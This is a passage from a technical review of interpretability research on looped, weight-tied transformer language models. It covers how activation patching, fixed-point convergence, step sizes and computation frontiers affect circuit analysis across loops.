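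Patching a single loop can also hide an effect. Wang and Reid changed the intermediate concept in Ouro-2.6B on prompts whose answer depended on it, for instance by replacing one country with another. Changing it in loops 2 to 4 switched the answer in 38% of trials, compared with 21% when they changed it only in loop 2. In the failed loop-2 trials, the new answer had typically risen to seventh place by the end of that loop, then fell to 44th as the old answer returned to first, so the later loops had recomputed the old concept.

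The result also depends on how much the researcher removes. Deleting one concept's direction in loop 2 left all 42 correct answers unchanged, while deleting ten directions left only six unchanged. A researcher who tried only the first deletion might have concluded that loop 2 plays no part in the answer.

### Most looped models settle into a cycle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined what happens to the state over many loops. A simple example shows what they were looking for. Take a state of one number and a block of two layers, where the first layer halves the state and the second adds the input, 3. Starting from zero, the state develops as follows:

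| Loop | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 2.994 | 5.994 |

The state approaches a cycle in which it is 3 after the first layer and 6 after the second. Each layer has its own fixed point, so the state still changes from layer to layer within each loop, while successive loops become identical.

Blayney and colleagues ran four models on 256 school-level maths problems and compared each layer's state with its state in loop 128. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted into a looped model all settled quickly. Ouro kept drifting, but it always runs four loops in training, so most of this drift happened in loops beyond those it was trained on. Over the first eight loops, each layer's attention pattern was still most similar to its own pattern in other loops in all four models.

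Re-reading the input helps the state settle, because the block can then let old content fade and rebuild it from the prompt. To test this, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae on at most 16 loops, with a fixed factor for how much of the state carries over. With a factor of 0.25, the layers behaved the same way up to loop 128. With a factor of 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the training range.

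They also compared each loop with an ordinary transformer, which tends to go through stages. Some layers mix information between tokens, middle layers build a representation of the content, and late layers refine the prediction of the next word. They measured mixing by the entropy of the attention weights, scaled to be 0 when a token attends to only one token and 1 when it attends equally to all the tokens it can see.

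| Model | What each loop repeats |
|---|---|
| Ouro | Stages much like those of a whole Llama model |
| Parcae | The stages of a similar model trained with one loop |
| Converted Llama | Only the middle stages of the original Llama |
| Huginn | Stages that match no known ordinary transformer |

The converted Llama has separate layers before and after the loop that handle the first and last stages. Ouro has no such layers, so the early layers of each loop after the first turn a nearly finished prediction back into a more general representation, which the late layers then refine again.

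This is good evidence for repetition, but only at a coarse level. Two loops can spread their attention equally widely and still attend to different words, or attend to the same words but use the information from them differently.

### What a loop does on average

Wang and Reid tested the two readings by computing the Jacobian from each layer in the unrolled graph to a later state and averaging it over 1,000 texts. They then used cosine similarity to compare these average effects between loops.

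| Effect measured on | Same place in different loops | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The final output (Ouro) | 0.676 | 0.711 for all pairs of layers |
| The end of the same loop (Ouro) | 0.885 | 0.716 for mismatched places |
| A state the same distance ahead (Huginn) | 0.9991 | 0.43 when shifted by one loop |

Two copies of the same layer were no more alike than any two layers when measured relative to the final output, but they were much more alike when measured relative to each loop. In Huginn, they were almost identical by the second measure. Wang and Reid conclude that both results are correct for their respective reference points.

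The evidence for the deeper network is weaker than this suggests. They ran the final-output test only on Ouro, and a repeated program would probably give the same result. A change in loop 1 passes through three more loops before it reaches the output, while a change in loop 4 passes through none, so the two would affect the output differently even if every loop did the same thing. In the two-layer example, raising the state by 1 after the first of ten loops changes the output by 0.002, while doing so after the ninth changes it by 0.5.

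The averages also don't show what happens on a single prompt. A block could have the same average effect in every loop even if it moves one step along a chain for some prompts and two for others.

### One step or two

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) measured progress on individual steps by decoding an answer from the trained models after every loop. Their prompts list the links of a small graph, such as "from 3 to 7", and ask which node you reach after eight steps from a given start. Training scored only the final answer, so it did not dictate how many steps the models completed in each loop.

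They trained twelve models with eight loops that differed only in their random seed. Five of these advanced one node per loop. Two others advanced two nodes per loop and then held the answer for the remaining loops. A model with six loops advanced by two nodes at first and by one later on. The weights are the same in every loop of a model, so the pace must depend on the state that enters the loop. (The step sizes compare the most common answer across all test prompts, so individual prompts may have behaved differently.)

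To test whether the state controls the step, Wu and colleagues froze a six-loop model and inserted a trained linear map before one extra loop. The map changes each token's vector separately and has no access to the rest of the graph, so the frozen block still has to find the next node. With one map, the extra loop advanced one node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without a map. With another map, it advanced two nodes in 98.2% of cases.

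The state has this effect mainly through attention. Suppose one run is at node C in a graph where C leads to D, and a second run is at node A in a graph where A leads to B and C leads to E. If the second run receives the first run's attention weights but keeps its own values, it should look up C in its own graph and answer E, which it did in 77.8% of cases. When it instead received the head's whole output from the first run, it answered D in 80.9% of cases.

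The researchers then swapped attention weights between a one-step run and a two-step run on the same prompt. With the two-step weights, the one-step run gave the two-step answer in 65.9% of cases, up from 0.1%. In the reverse swap, the two-step run gave the one-step answer in 78.5% of cases, up from 0.5%.

This gives an outline of a step-shared explanation, in which the incoming state sets the attention weights and these select which link the block follows. It resembles the rule for "not" in sentiment networks, where the state also determines what fixed weights do next. But the trained maps may push the model into states it wouldn't reach by itself. Wu and colleagues also chose three models for the attention tests because those models' own paths already showed both step sizes. The maps also stopped working with repeated use. The one-step map was right in only 56.3% of cases by the third extra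 loop and about 10% by the eighth, which is chance in a graph of ten nodes.

The available steps also depend on training. When Wu and colleagues trained models to advance one node per loop, a map could make them take one step in 100% of cases but two steps in only 13.2%. For models trained only on the final answer, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%. The maps therefore seem to select among operations the block has already learned.

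### A frontier that moves with each loop

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found that the number of loops a model is allowed in training largely determines how large its steps are. In their main task, each token represents a way of rearranging a few objects, and the model must give the combined result of all the rearrangements so far at every position. The answer at position 10 therefore depends on the first ten tokens.

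The models solved these sequences from left to right. With each loop, the solved part grew by a roughly constant number of positions. Zhang and colleagues call its edge the computation frontier. The table shows the frontier's speed for rearrangements of four objects.

| Loops allowed for 32 tokens | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 4.00 |

Training thus produced almost exactly the slowest pace that would finish in time. But Wu and colleagues' two faster eight-loop models went twice as fast as they needed to. Scoring only the final answer may allow more freedom in pace than scoring every position.

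Patching confirmed that the frontier is part of the computation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one token in one loop, the damage spread only to later tokens that the frontier hadn't reached yet. Solved positions no longer depended on the tokens before them. The models differed in whether a solved position recovered when its own state was replaced. In one model it recovered almost completely, so a patch there would suggest the state didn't matter. In three others, the damage was almost total and permanent.

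Once the frontier has reached the end, the state may settle, and many common measurements then become uninformative. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a fixed point $h^*$ of the block $f$:

1. Since $f(h^*) = h^*$, skipping further loops has no effect on the output.
2. Every later loop starts from the same state and uses the same weights, so it has the same Jacobian.
3. Its features and the links between them are also the same, so a circuit drawn for one settled loop matches a circuit drawn for any other.

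None of this depends on how the model reached $h^*$. A model that solved the problem step by step over the first ten loops looks the same afterwards as one that guessed the answer in the first loop. Zhang and colleagues showed this problem in practice by training 64 models on two simpler tasks. In all 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping a single loop never changed the answer to a solved example. Yet accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100% across the 64 models, and no measure of similarity between loops predicted it.

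Huginn's similarity of 0.9991 is weak evidence about what the model does in its first few loops, where it finds the answer. The figure compares effects leading up to loops 8 and 12. Huginn settles quickly, so its state is nearly the same at both loops, and because the weights are also the same, the Jacobians must be nearly the same too.

Zhang and colleagues instead measure when each position's answer stops changing, and study the loops before that point. They use models with at most 25 million parameters and leave Huginn and Ouro for future work. A frontier will be harder to find in a language model, because ordinary text has no known correct answer for each position and loop.

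### Tracing features through the loops

When Zhang and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2026, no one had applied feature-level circuit tracing, which follows recognizable concepts instead of whole layers, to weight-tied loops. There still seems to be no published example. The closest work is *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in diffusion transformers, models that produce an image by repeatedly running the same network to remove noise. Its transcoders receive the current time step as an extra input, so one dictionary of features can serve every step while allowing for differences between them. For a looped transformer, the loop number could replace the time step.

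Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) separate the loops in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, but they trace influence back to training examples. The gradient for a shared weight is a sum with one term for every loop and token. They keep the terms for different loops separate because a training example that helps in early loops and hurts in late ones can have a total influence near zero. Edge scores can cancel in the same way when a researcher adds them up over time steps.

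### What a settled loop does to a circuit diagram

In a complete diagram of a looped model, most of the layer copies may do little. With 32 tokens, 32 loops and a frontier that moves one position per loop, the frontier passes through only 32 of the 1,024 combinations of token and loop. At the others, the answer is either not yet available or already computed. In Huginn, 32 loops give 128 copies of the looped layers at every token. If the state has settled after ten loops, 88 of these copies repeat what the diagram already shows.

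*Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) gives another sign that late loops add little. It examines a design in which each layer can vary how much it reads from every earlier block and loop. The path through all the loops had 33.7% of the total weight with three loops but 0.05% with seven, where the most likely paths never reached the later loops.

Activation patching won't remove these extra copies, because late states can get high patching scores here, as they do in a graph unrolled in time. In the two-layer example with ten loops, the state after loop 9 has about 250 times as much influence on the output as the state after loop 1, but skipping loop 10 changes the output by only 0.006. A search based on patching would therefore keep the late loops and might drop the early ones, where most of the computation happens.

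Still, a late loop can be necessary even when it computes nothing new. If loop 10 in the example runs without its input, the output falls from 5.994 to 2.994. Wang and Reid found the same kind of dependence in Huginn, whose late loops keep rebuilding the answer from the prompt. When they reduced the re-read prompt to a quarter of its strength or less in the last four of 16 loops, the next word changed for all eight test prompts. When they replaced the prompt with one that differed by a single word, the answer always changed to fit the new prompt, even when they waited until after loop 12 to switch.

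A readable diagram could therefore show the early loops separately and draw all the settled loops as a single node that maintains the answer, with an edge from the input if the model re-reads it. The researcher would have to check that skipping one of those loops makes no difference, and repeat the check for different prompts, because the answer can settle later on some prompts than on others. For 92% of tokens in ordinary text, Ouro's top prediction after loop 3 is already the final one. But when Wang and Reid gave it the sum 47 + 38, a partial answer appeared in loop 2, and the full answer settled in the middle layers only in loop 4.
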